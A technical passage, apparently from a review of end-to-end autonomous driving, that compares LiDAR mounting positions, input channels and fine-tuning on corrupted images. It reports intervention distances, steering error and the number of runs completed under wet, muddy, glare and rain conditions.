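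Between test sessions, the LiDAR moved from the centre of the roof to the front. The team adjusted the image crop to compensate, but the safety driver still had to take over far more often. The table shows the average distance between interventions and the average steering error on recordings from the same road and season.

| LiDAR network | Distance, original position (m) | Distance, new position (m) | Steering error, original position | Steering error, new position |
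|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,221 | 436 | 5.9° | 7.5° |
| Second | 4,233 | 481 | 6.1° | 8.0° |
| Third | 2,811 | 252 | 5.9° | 9.6° |

The distance between interventions fell to about a tenth of what it had been, while the error on recordings rose by only 27–64%. The two sessions took place in November and May, so the season may explain some of the change. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the training data included drives from May to October and the camera networks drove reasonably well in the May session.

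Moving the crop one pixel left or right also visibly changed the car's position on the road and made certain turns harder. The cropped image was 258 pixels wide and covered 90°, so one pixel is about 0.35°, or 12 cm at 20 m. Tampuu and colleagues did not measure the effect, but under the feedback model, such a small shift could matter when it is the same in every frame.

Error on recordings predicted driving better here than in the Passat study. Across 17 test drives, it had a correlation of −0.76 with the distance between interventions. The models in these drives differed greatly, for example because the LiDAR had been moved or the red and blue channels of the camera image had been swapped. The smoothness of the predicted steering was about as good a predictor (−0.72), even though it isn't measured against the human driver. Steering that jumps between nearly identical frames may mean that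 the network handles the scene poorly.

With a network trained only on the reflected light in the LiDAR image, the car drove 4,223 m between interventions, as far as with most networks trained on all three parts of the image. With one trained only on distance, it drove 76 m. For following a road, the LiDAR was therefore useful mainly as a camera with its own light source. It also worked at night, when one network drove 1,027 m between interventions on one drive and 2,792 m on another, but on snow-covered roads the three networks tested drove only 226 to 425 m. TransFuser's LiDAR grid records the positions of points but not the strength of their reflections, so it leaves out the information that mattered most for following the road in these tests.

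### Training on altered images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether further training on altered images would make the Passat's camera network more robust. They made one altered copy of each training image, with a random change at a random level, and mixed these copies with the originals. They then tested the network with and without this extra training in real conditions, with three runs in each.

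| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Fine-tuned network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fine-tuned network also drove slightly closer to the reference path in normal conditions, with an average deviation of 1.02 m against 1.18 m. It had trained on about twice as many images, but Lambertenghi and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained on extra unaltered images. Some of the artificial changes, including raindrops and glare, also imitated the test conditions. Both versions were tested on the street where they had trained, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

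They did not repeat the experiment for LiDAR. The modular pipeline's obstacle detector groups LiDAR points by fixed rules, so it has no network to retrain. The variance-guided model combines camera and LiDAR, and the effect on the camera network suggests that part of this model's lead on Longest6 could come from training on faulty inputs. Training TransFuser on the same faults would show how much the weighting itself contributes.
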